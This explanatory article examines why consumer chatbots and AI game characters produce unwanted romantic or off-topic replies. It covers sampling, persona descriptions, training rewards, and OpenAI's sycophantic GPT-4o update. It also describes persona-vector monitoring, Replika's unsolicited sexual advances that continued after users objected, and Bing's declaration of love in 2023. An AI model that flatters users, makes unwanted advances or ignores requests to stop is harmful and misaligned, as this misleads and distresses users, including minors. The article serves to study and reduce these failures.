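# Unexpected romantic and off-topic replies from consumer chatbots: causes, constraints and monitoring

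## What counts as an unexpected output, and how a consumer chatbot is built

A consumer chatbot is a program that converses with members of the public, in writing or in speech. Companies put chatbots into games, companion apps, toys and customer service. Most recent ones run on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given everything before it. This makes the conversation flexible, but it also means that a chatbot will occasionally flirt with a customer, profess love, swear or go off topic against the company's wishes.

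An unexpected output is a reply that the product's designers did not intend and would not have approved for that user and setting. Designers often welcome surprises, so a reply must be more than surprising to count. *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (2025), a survey, describes an interactive fiction game whose characters ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Players could speak freely, and their conversations led to storylines and relationships that the designers had not planned. Players who liked exploring enjoyed this. In *Video game studios are powering up NPCs with AI*, Parvini (2024) reported that the cofounder of *Retail Mage*, a game about a magical furniture shop, was delighted to see players flirt with the customers and get realistic answers. Nobody had planned those replies, but the studio approved of them when it saw them, so they fall outside the definition.

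### Written lines and generated lines

A non-player character (NPC) is a game character controlled by software, such as a guard or a shopkeeper. For decades, writers wrote every line an NPC could speak. An editor could read the whole script, and a tester could in principle click through every branch. If a guard flirted with the player, someone had written that line and someone else had let it through. With generated dialogue, a model composes the line while the player waits, and the player is the first person to see it.

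This changes the writer's job. Virginie Mosser, a narrative director at the French publisher Ubisoft, spent a year and a half creating characters for NEO NPC, a prototype the company showed in 2024. She used to invent a character's past and hopes and draw on them to write dialogue. For NEO NPC, according to Ubisoft, she gives the same material to a model, which improvises the dialogue, and Mélanie Lopez Malet, a data scientist, helps steer the model. The team talks to the model and, when a reply doesn't fit the character, looks for the cause. The team therefore approves lines only after the model has produced them, and only the lines that someone on the team happened to see.

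Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. Under the North American ratings body's procedure for boxed games, described in ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher fills in a questionnaire before release and supplies a video of the most extreme content, including relevant material that players cannot reach. That works for a game with finite content. Valve, which runs the Steam store, has had to separate AI content made during development from AI content generated while the game is running, as its *Content Survey* shows. Valve reviews the first kind like any other content. It cannot read the second kind in advance, so it asks the developer to describe the guardrails against illegal material. According to the law firm Fenwick's *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026), legal exposure is also coming to depend less on what a studio wrote and more on whether it built reasonable safeguards.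 In a magazine article carried by Readly (2024), a sceptic, Cook, asked how anyone could check an NPC "that can talk about anything". Nobody can check everything such an NPC might say, so a team can only make bad lines rarer and find them sooner.

Many games will mix the two methods. *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game set in imperial China, has chatbot NPCs alongside a conventional story. According to GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?*, these NPCs neither replace the major characters nor affect the game's lore.

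### One message, from the player to the reply

The following case and its figures are invented. A studio runs a fantasy game for players aged 13 and over. A language model generates the lines of one character, a shopkeeper in a harbour town who sells rope, lamps and potions. Players have 400,000 conversations with her a day, with ten replies in each, so the model writes four million replies a day. The studio wants her to be warm, a little nosy and keen to sell. She may discuss her goods, her prices and town gossip, and she may treat regular customers as friends, but she may not make romantic advances to anyone.

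That range of subjects and relationships is the product's scope, and a reply can fall outside it without being offensive. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes a player of *Where Winds Meet* who asked an NPC what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. The NPC recommended deep-frying the potatoes, though it acknowledged that Song-dynasty China had no ketchup.

Suppose a player types to the shopkeeper: "Still open? It's past midnight." The game does not send that sentence to the model alone.

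The model first reads the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and then the user's messages. The shopkeeper's system prompt contains the rules and her persona, which is the character the model plays, including its traits, knowledge and manner of speaking. For example, Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, written for outside creators who build their own worlds ("islands") in the game *Fortnite*, advises them to define a clear identity and values, keep descriptions short, repeat the essential facts, and supply sample lines and catchphrases. Creators can also add constraints, such as a limit of ten words per reply. Epic has allowed them to publish islands with such characters since July 30, 2026.

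The conversation history comes next. A language model does not by itself retain earlier exchanges, so the product supplies them again with each new message. In *Fortnite* the software records them automatically. If several characters share a voice channel, it also copies each one's conversation to the others, according to Epic Games' *NPC Persona component*. One character's odd remark can therefore become part of the input for another character's next line.

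Many products add stored memory, or information saved from earlier sessions, such as the fact that a player bought a lamp on Tuesday. Companion apps, which offer an ongoing personal relationship, rely heavily on it. *Fortnite* characters have no stored memory, and their session clears after each round. A game may also insert facts about its world, such as the hour and the stock on the shelves. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a mapping study, lists memory, document retrieval, world state, planning and tool calls among the components that ground and control what an NPC says. Tool calls let the model trigger actions in the game.

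All of this reaches the model as one long text. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token it knows by how well it would continue the text. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. An instruction such as "never flirt" is processed like the rest of the text, so it makes a flirtatious line less probable but not impossible.

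The finished reply usually passes through a filter, a separate program that checks messages from the user or the model and can block or replace them. For example, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PANGeA, a system for generated role-playing games that uses a language model as a validator to keep what players type within the designer's rules. In spoken dialogue, a reply may start before the filter has finished. Epic's software signals that a *Fortnite* character has begun to speak before moderation is complete. It signals again once the line is final, whether that is the original or a canned replacement. A player could therefore presumably hear the first words of a line that the filter then rejects.

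Finally, the product displays the reply or speaks it aloud. In *Fortnite*, Epic's own models take in the player's audio and produce text, which ElevenLabs software turns into speech, according to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. A demonstration for the robot-combat game *Mecha BREAK* used more stages: speech recognition and the dialogue model ran on the player's machine, a cloud service supplied the voice, and another program animated the face. Each stage can add something that the text did not contain. For example, "Come back soon" may sound flirtatious in a breathy voice, but a filter that reads only text would pass it.

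### Why the same message gets different replies

Two players who both ask about the midnight opening will rarely send the same input, because their histories and memories differ. But even identical input can produce different replies. The model's scores do not settle which token comes next. The software converts them into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top candidates. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

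$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the shopkeeper's reply so far is "For you, always open," and the model can continue with only three words, "traveller" with a score of 5, "friend" with 3 and "darling" with 1. (These numbers are invented, and a real model weighs many thousands of tokens.) At a temperature of 1, "traveller" has a probability of 87%, "friend" 12% and "darling" 1.6%. At a temperature of 0.5, "darling" falls to 0.03%, or about one draw in 3,000. A low temperature is therefore very effective at suppressing rare words, but it makes the character more repetitive and doesn't help when the unwanted word has the highest score. If "darling" is drawn, it becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can affect the words that follow.

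Replies still vary in practice at temperature 0, even though the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a large open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies vary because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

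Engineers can remove this variation. The lab rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. This method is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. A game studio would benefit modestly. It could exactly reproduce the reply behind a complaint if it had kept the whole input, but players would go on typing new things.

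Whether a model does something it should not can also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of draws). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got different treatment at least once, such as a refusal in one run and compliance in another. With only the seed changing, the figure was 5–12% at temperature 0 and 12–24% at temperature 1. Some of this is noise from the language model that labelled the replies, and none of the requests concerned romance. The finding most likely to apply to romance seems to be that instability varied by topic. Requests about copyrighted text, where it is unclear what counts as harm, were unstable in 89% of cases, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Flirtation in a game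 is probably more like the copyright requests.

An employee who tries the midnight question once and gets a sensible answer has seen only one of the possible replies. If one in 100,000 of the shopkeeper's 4 million daily replies is an unwanted advance, players receive 40 of them a day.

### Where an unwanted reply comes from

Unwanted replies that look alike on the screen can have quite different origins, and a remedy for one origin may do nothing about another.

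- Unprompted: the user did nothing to invite the reply. Ubisoft's team created a physically attractive female character, and her answers veered towards the "flirtatious and seductive". Any player might meet such a reply, so the team has to change the character description or the model.
- Reached by drift: over a long conversation the chatbot moves gradually away from its intended persona, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love to a journalist in 2023. The opening replies may be faultless. The remedy has to act on length and history, for example by restating the persona or starting afresh.
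- Provoked: the user deliberately tried to obtain the reply. *Fortnite* players coaxed an AI Darth Vader into swearing, as 3DM's *《堡垒之夜》开始为NPC加入AI语音 即将推出对话功能* (2026) recalls. A better character description will not stop determined people, so the team needs filters and limits that hold up under pressure.
- Caused by a faulty instruction: the model follows a text that somebody wrote badly. Epic gives the example of a restaurant cashier who talks about perfecting their craft in the kitchen, because the prompt never specified that the character only works the register. One added sentence corrects it, if anyone thinks to look there.
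- Permitted: the company's own rules allow the reply, as Meta's internal guidelines once allowed romantic talk with children. Such a reply is unwelcome without being unexpected. Filters and tests built to those rules will pass it every time, and only a change to the rules helps.

Real cases are harder to sort than the list suggests, because the same reply can have different causes. Suppose the shopkeeper tells a customer, "I'd close the shop for you." The player may have spent half an hour trying to get that reply, or the system prompt may contain the phrase "never turn a customer down", which its author meant to apply to sales. To find out, somebody has to read the preceding conversation and the instructions in force that day. If the prompt is at fault and the studio responds by tightening its filter against troublemakers, the advances will continue in whatever wording the filter misses.

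An unexpected reply can also have more than one origin. Dastoor's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Now Flirting With AI NPCs* describes a *Where Winds Meet* player who propositioned an NPC whose husband was away at war, and the NPC went along with it. The player provoked the reply, but a persona that gives way so easily is arguably also a fault. Intent is hard to infer from a log. Fenwick points out that some players test the boundaries on purpose while others stumble across them, and a 13-year-old who asks the shopkeeper "do you love me?" may be doing either.

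### Why romance is a hard case

A filter can judge slurs largely from the text, because a slur is wrong from nearly any character to nearly any player. Whether a romantic line is acceptable depends on the user's age, what the user was looking for and what the product promised, and the model may have no information about any of these. For example, one adult may have bought a game for lines like "Stay a while, the shop is dull without you." Another adult, who only wanted to buy lamp oil from the shopkeeper, might find the same line creepy, and it is unacceptable when the player is a child.

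Companies therefore set different limits on romantic and sexual content. *Where Winds Meet* rewards players for raising certain NPCs' affection, according to Space4Games' *Where Winds Meet*, so some affectionate replies there are intended. Epic forbids virtual romance with generated characters in *Fortnite*, according to Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026). Valve will not ship games that generate adults-only sexual content live.

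The shopkeeper's studio sets its rule for the youngest players it admits and bans romance for everyone, so it doesn't need to know who is typing. Some adults miss out on flirtation they would have enjoyed. The studio still wants the shopkeeper to be warm, and warmth can gradually become flirtation. "My dear" is probably fine from a jovial merchant, but "my darling" at one in the morning probably isn't. Someone at the studio has to decide where to draw the line between them and write it down with examples before a prompt or filter can apply it.

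## How character descriptions and training produce unwanted flirtation

After the team behind Ubisoft's NEO NPC prototype described the looks of an attractive female character, her answers turned seductive and the developers "had to reprogram it", Malet told Ubisoft's news site. Nobody at Ubisoft seems to have asked for a flirtatious character. The company mentions her as an example of the stereotypes that a language model can bring into a game. It doesn't give the wording of her description, the number of answers that went wrong or the change that fixed the problem. The episode is decent evidence that a description can have this effect, but other studios can't learn from it how often to expect the effect or which words to avoid.

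### How a description brings in traits nobody wrote

Malet describes a language model as a box of concepts and statistics that produces words that tend to occur together. A character description shifts those statistics. For example, adding the sentence "She is strikingly beautiful, with a playful smile" to the harbour-town shopkeeper's persona affects her dialogue in four steps.

1. The sentence sits in the system prompt, so it is part of the text behind every reply she gives.
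2. The model learned which words continue a text well from an enormous body of writing, much of it fiction, where a woman who enters with a remark about her smile often becomes somebody's love interest.
3. Words that suit such a scene therefore score higher, even if the player has only asked whether the shop is open. "Always open" loses ground to "For you, always open."
4. Once she has said something flirtatious, her next reply continues a text in which she is already flirting.

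A rough formula shows why one adjective can matter so much. Let $d$ be the description and $k$ the kind of scene that the text resembles:

$$P(\text{flirt} \mid d) = \sum_k P(k \mid d)\,P(\text{flirt} \mid k)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every scene is either shop talk or romance, and that 20% of replies are flirtatious in a romance scene and 0.001% in shop talk. If the plain description makes a romance scene 0.1% likely, about one reply in 4,800 is flirtatious. If the added sentence raises that likelihood to 2%, about one in 250 is. Flirtation becomes 19 times as common, even though the added sentence doesn't refer to it. This is only a way to think about the effect, because a real model doesn't pick from a list of scenes. Still, it suggests that deleting "beautiful" may not help much if the description still includes the playful smile.

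A name may bring in traits in the same way. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people who tried to leave AI companions, includes an interview with a woman who described a relationship with a character that another user had based on a figure from a book she didn't know. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. The model may have picked up his possessiveness from the book, or the character's creator may have written it into the description, and she had no way to tell which.

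### What controlled studies have found

Researchers have tested parts of this account by changing only a character or its appearance. The studies below measured judgments, emotions and agreement. None counted flirtatious replies, so applying their results to flirtation is an inference.

The closest evidence on Ubisoft's attractive character comes from a study of pictures. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested whether models that take images as input attribute unrelated qualities to more attractive people. Attractiveness shifted the answers significantly in 28 of 33 scenarios on one model, 32 on another and all 33 on a third. On Qwen2, the mean score for "outgoing" over "shy" was 0.49 for the more attractive versions and 0.30 for the others, and for "loving" over "cold" it was 0.41 against 0.30. A model that portrays a shopkeeper as outgoing, confident and loving is already partway to portraying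 a flirtatious one. The word "beautiful" in a written description seems likely to have the same effect as a beautiful picture, but these results don't establish that.

In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) told five versions of Meta's Llama model to adopt the identity of the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner, and compared the answers with those of the same model without a persona. In one experiment, the model had to classify descriptions of controlling or abusive behaviour while the user hinted at the right or the wrong answer. The newer Llama 3 models followed the hints more with every persona than without one. They followed them most with male personas and least with female ones, although the researchers had expected female personas to be more easily influenced. On the older Llama 2 models, personas made the answers less responsive to the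 hints. One of those models left almost 90% of the questions about abuse unanswered, so its scores are based on few replies.

A single relationship word therefore changed how readily a model gave way to the user on questions about abuse and control, and the difference between male and female personas was probably the opposite of what a designer would have guessed. The reversal between Llama 2 and Llama 3 is awkward for a studio because a description that works well on this year's model may produce different behavior after an upgrade, even if nobody has changed the text.

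The shopkeeper's writer also wants her to be warm, which can make her more likely to agree with users. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 small models. They scored each persona's agreeableness by having each model answer a 40-item personality questionnaire as that persona. They then presented the personas with 4,950 opinions, each with a request for agreement such as "Don't you agree?" On nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 8B, but it was negative (−0.48) on the largest model tested, GPT-OSS 20B.

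In the same data, however, the average persona agreed with users less than the plain assistant did on most of the models. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 36% without a persona and averaged 5% with one. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model a role to stick to. Part of the drop could also come from their scoring, which looked for keywords and patterns and might have missed a pirate agreeing in pirate talk. If their explanation is right, the risk for a studio lies less in giving its chatbot a character than in making niceness that character's main trait. A very agreeable shopkeeper would be the most likely to play along when a customer starts flirting.

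### How training rewards warmth and flattery

A character description can only draw on habits that the model already has, and companies strengthen or weaken those habits in training. A model first learns from a large amount of text (pretraining). Its developer then shows it examples of ideal replies, which teach it a manner as well as facts. If those replies are full of compliments, the model learns to compliment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users when they should correct or resist them.

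After the examples comes reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score (the reward) usually combines several signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked the reply. With one main signal and one signal from users' thumbs-up ratings, the reward could be

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

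where $w$ is the weight on the ratings. Suppose a user announces that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell paintings. A cautious reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on ratings, while a cheering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented too.) The cautious reply wins as long as $w$ is below 0.375. Above that, training pushes the model towards cheering, though neither signal has changed and nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

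Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, measured how strongly people prefer flattery in three large collections of human judgments comparing replies. They took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more validating than its rival and subtracted the percentage in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was right, such as when the user had made a valid claim.

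This weakens but doesn't disprove the popular account that models learn flattery from raters who love it. On claims about morals and personal relationships that the researchers' grader marked as invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes for the reply they like better, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset collected from annotators in five countries. Results therefore depend heavily on who does the rating and what they think their job is. A companion app that learns from its own users' votes is more like Chatbot Arena, and its conversations are mostly about personal relationships.

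Many developers now have another language model do the scoring against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values that were likely to make such a judge favour flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model against criteria that stressed these values and against criteria that played them down. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the criteria stressed them. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce it; values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. But a studio that tells an automated judge to reward "warm, supportive, attentive" shopkeeper lines is rewarding similar values.

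Engagement measures, such as session length or whether the user returns the next day, can add to this pressure. A player who enjoys the shopkeeper's flirting stays longer, but so does one who spends ten messages telling her to stop. A measure that counts messages scores both as successes, so a company that trains on it or uses it to choose between versions will favour the flirtatious shopkeeper, even if nobody at the company has read her replies.

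### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such shift in unusual detail. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account, says the company wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, but the updated model flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on May 2, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

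The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. This corresponds to a higher $w$ in the formula above. Stored memory of the user made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect across 14 models, where placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

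Most of OpenAI's checks before release had good results. Scores on the standard test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, looked fine. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the rest kept the old one, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it. That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had been used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

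Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but these weren't yet part of the release process. It trusted the good metrics over the testers' vague unease, and has since called that "the wrong call".

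The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said on April 29 that free users had the old model back overnight and paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when metrics are good, and to give testers' impressions more weight.

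OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Both accounts also cover only flattery, not romance. For a game studio, the case matters mainly because the developer changed a model's character without meaning to. If another company updates the model behind the shopkeeper, she may become more ingratiating even though her description hasn't changed.

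### Finding a trait inside the model

Relying on testers' impressions is slow and imprecise, so researchers have looked for ways to measure a trait inside the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced one called the persona vector. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that personality traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, and that software can find a trait's direction from only a plain-language description of the trait.

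For flirtation, the procedure would begin with two opposite instructions, such as "flirt with the customer" and "keep strictly to business". The model answers the same questions under each. The software records the activations $h(x)$ for every answer $x$, averages them within each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

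Here $A$ is the set of flirtatious answers and $B$ the set of businesslike ones. Whatever the two groups have in common, such as grammar or the subject of the questions, largely cancels out, and the difference $v$ is the persona vector. To monitor a new reply, the team measures how far its activations point along the vector:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A higher score means the model represents the reply as more flirtatious. The team can also suppress the trait without retraining by subtracting a multiple of $v$ from the activations while the model is writing.

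The team can use the same score to flag training data before training on it. For each example, the team scores both the reply in the data and the reply that the model would have written to the same message. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, the replies in a batch of shop dialogues average 2.3 and the model's own replies average 0.8. Training on that batch would probably make the model more flirtatious, even if no single line looks improper to a human reader. The team can then read the highest-scoring examples and drop or rewrite them. If the direction for flirtation lies close to the one for friendliness, the method will also flag the warmth that the studio wants.

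*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took a vector for sycophancy from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) after 12.6 billion of about 6 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 0.2%. Adding it to a finished base model, Apertus-8B, raised the judged sycophancy of the replies by a statistically significant 4.7 points. The trait was thus present in some form long before any user had rated a reply. Ratings seem to select and strengthen something that the model first picked up from ordinary text.

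*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy with vectors for roles. Google's Gemma 2 27B gave sycophantic answers 59.7% of the time. The purpose-made vector cut that rate by 8.9 percentage points, and the vector for a "skeptic" role cut it by 9.6. On Qwen 3 32B, the reductions were 20.9 and 18.1 points. The skeptic vector worked about as well even though it wasn't designed to reduce sycophancy, so the choice of character and the tendency to flatter appear to share some of the same mechanisms.

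All of this requires access to the model's activations, which a studio has if it runs an open model on its own servers. A studio that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, so it has to judge the shopkeeper by her replies.

### The Replika reviews

Replika, Luka's companion app, is the best-documented case of unwanted advances on a large scale. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews written on the US Google Play store between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. A language model then picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people checked these and rejected 240, which left 800.

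In 177 of those 800 reviews (22.1%), users reported that the chatbot carried on after they had objected. In 106 (13.2%), they reported receiving sexual pictures they hadn't requested or demands for photos of themselves. In 93 (11.6%), the chatbot made an advance and the app then offered a paid subscription. One reviewer received a prompt to view blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message of a first conversation, because the chatbot "missed" the reviewer. A review could fall into several groups, and 317 were too vague to classify. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors.

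The first percentage is a share of the reviews that complained of harassment. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* misreports it as "22% of users". The 800 reviews are 0.5% of all those collected, but that isn't the rate at which Replika harassed people, because most users never write a review. Those who do are often angry, as the researchers acknowledge, while someone who received an advance may delete the app without writing one. The 800 reviews would represent 8,000 affected people if one in ten complained, and 800,000 if one in a thousand did. Reviews also don't record how many conversations went well. They are good evidence that a problem exists and of what it looks like, but not of how common it is.

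Changes over time are only slightly easier to interpret. Complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's characters gained the ability to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews. (The study gives December 2023 for the peak, but its data end two months earlier and its timeline points to December 2022, when male characters gained the ability to send erotic selfies.) Complaints fell after Luka restricted erotic role-play in 2023, which fits the idea that product decisions drove them. However, Futurism's *Those Horny Chatbots Are Apparently Now Sexually Harassing Users* (2023) observed that many one-star reviews coincided with a wave of odd advertising for the app. The advertisements may have brought in different users, or given existing users a reason to complain, without any change in the chatbot's replies.

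### Malfunction, training data or business model?

Afsaneh Razi, who helped lead the study, told Drexel University that the behaviour "isn't an anomaly or a malfunction". She thinks companies probably train chatbots on their own users' conversations without screening out harmful ones. Some of those users welcomed sexual talk, which the chatbot then repeats to people who don't. In Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, the researchers add a commercial cause: the company charged for romantic and sexual role-play, so it stood to earn money from enticing messages.

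Replika did not respond to Live Science's request for comment, but the company says on its website that it trained the chatbot on more than 100 million dialogues from across the web and removed harmful material using crowdworkers and classification software. Users can also "teach" the chatbot by voting down bad replies and choosing a relationship such as friend or mentor. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, said in February 2023 that the app was always meant to be more of a therapeutic outlet, according to an article preserved in the AI Incident Database.

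The training explanation is plausible for text that the model generated. Kuyda wrote on Reddit that, as of August 2021, Replika ran on its own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which the company had tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, who are more inclined than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. A model that learns from their feedback may produce replies that suit them but appal a woman who wants to talk about her anxiety. But Replika began to generate replies with GPT-2 only in March 2020, so feedback on that model can't explain the earlier complaints, which go back to the app's debut in 2017.

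The blurred pictures are hard to explain without a commercial motive. People at the company, not the language model, built the photo feature, blurred the results and attached a payment screen, so in that sense the researchers are right that nothing malfunctioned. But this doesn't show that the wish for revenue shaped the other advances. A paywall affects what a model writes only if somebody scripts the teasing lines or trains the model on a reward that rises with subscriptions, and we can't tell from reviews whether Luka did either.

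Some of the complaints do describe a malfunction. In 85 reviews, users described safety measures failing. The chatbot ignored downvotes, carried on after users said "stop", or made advances although the user had picked a different relationship. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent this. Paying customers with sibling or mentor settings had the same trouble, which is evidence against a purely commercial explanation because the company had no subscription left to sell them. Razi's statement is therefore too sweeping. Training probably made the advances likely, the company chose to sell some of them, and the controls that should have stopped the rest didn't work.

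Other apps allow a partial comparison with Replika. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, classed 665 posts (20.2%) as being about risky or undesired chatbot behaviour, and many of these users reported unsolicited or exaggerated sexual advances. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a woman complained that her companion turned every topic into something sexual and called this part of his nature. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have made. One user complimented a character once and she immediately proposed. However, far more users complained of too little sexual content, after the company had restricted it. Chatbots therefore seem to make advances even without Replika's blurred pictures, but companion apps in general have reasons to keep people talking, so the comparison doesn't rule out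 the business model as a cause.

Luka's own records could distinguish between the explanations if they marked each advance as scripted or generated and included the user's subscription, relationship setting and app version. If sales were the cause, advances should cluster just before subscription offers and drop sharply once a user has paid. If training data was the cause, they should continue after payment and change when the company retrains the model. If the controls were faulty, advances should be as frequent under "brother" as under "romantic partner". An experiment would provide better evidence. Luka could switch off subscription offers for a random half of new users without changing the model, then separately give a random half a model trained without users' romantic conversations. The written definition of the training reward would show whether subscriptions or session length ever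 counted towards it.

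## How long conversations change a chatbot's behaviour

A suggestive character description or training that rewards flattery can cause problems from a chatbot's first reply. Other chatbots start well and go wrong an hour later, when the model and instructions are the same and only the conversation has changed.

### The Bing chatbot in February 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for two hours. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023) recounts that the chatbot was cordial at first. Roose then asked about its "shadow self", a psychological term for the usually repressed side of a person. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be human, that its real name was Sydney and, eventually, that it was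 in love with him. When Roose said he was happily married, it replied that he and his wife didn't love each other. He tried several times to change the subject, but it kept returning to love until the conversation ended.

Roose had prompted some of the strange replies by asking the chatbot about a hidden self, but he hadn't asked for a declaration of love, and he tried to change the subject when the chatbot made one.

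In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". The company thought that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages. Copying the user's tone would explain why a chatbot turns rude with a rude user, but it explains Roose's case less well, because he seems to have been baffled rather than romantically interested.

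Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns. It added a counter showing users how many turns they had left, and a choice of tone from "Precise" to "Creative". It said the limit was temporary and that it intended to raise it. The limit severely restricted a product that people were using for long, exploratory chats. Whether such a restriction is justified depends on how length causes bad replies, which could happen in two quite different ways.

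### More replies and riskier replies

The simpler possibility is that every reply carries the same small risk, and a long conversation just has more replies in it. If each reply has a probability $p$ of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply among $n$ is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ that any one reply is romantic or off-topic is 0.01%, the risk of getting at least one such reply is 0.1% over ten replies and about 2% over 200. The risk rises only because there are more replies, since the chatbot itself hasn't changed. A player who has 20 chats of ten replies each with the harbour-town shopkeeper runs the same 2% risk as a player who has one chat of 200 replies.

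The other possibility is persona drift, in which the chatbot gradually moves away from its intended character and the probability itself rises. By the shopkeeper's sixtieth reply, the text that the model continues includes 59 of her earlier replies, which may well be longer than her instructions. If she said "my dear" in reply 12 and "I was hoping it was you" in reply 30, something slightly more flirtatious is a natural continuation. Each reply then needs its own probability $p_i$:

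$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose the risk starts at 0.01% and grows by 2% of its current value with each reply. This growth rate is invented to illustrate how much drift could matter.

| Replies | Constant risk | Risk that grows with each reply |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 200 in one conversation | 2.0% | 23% |
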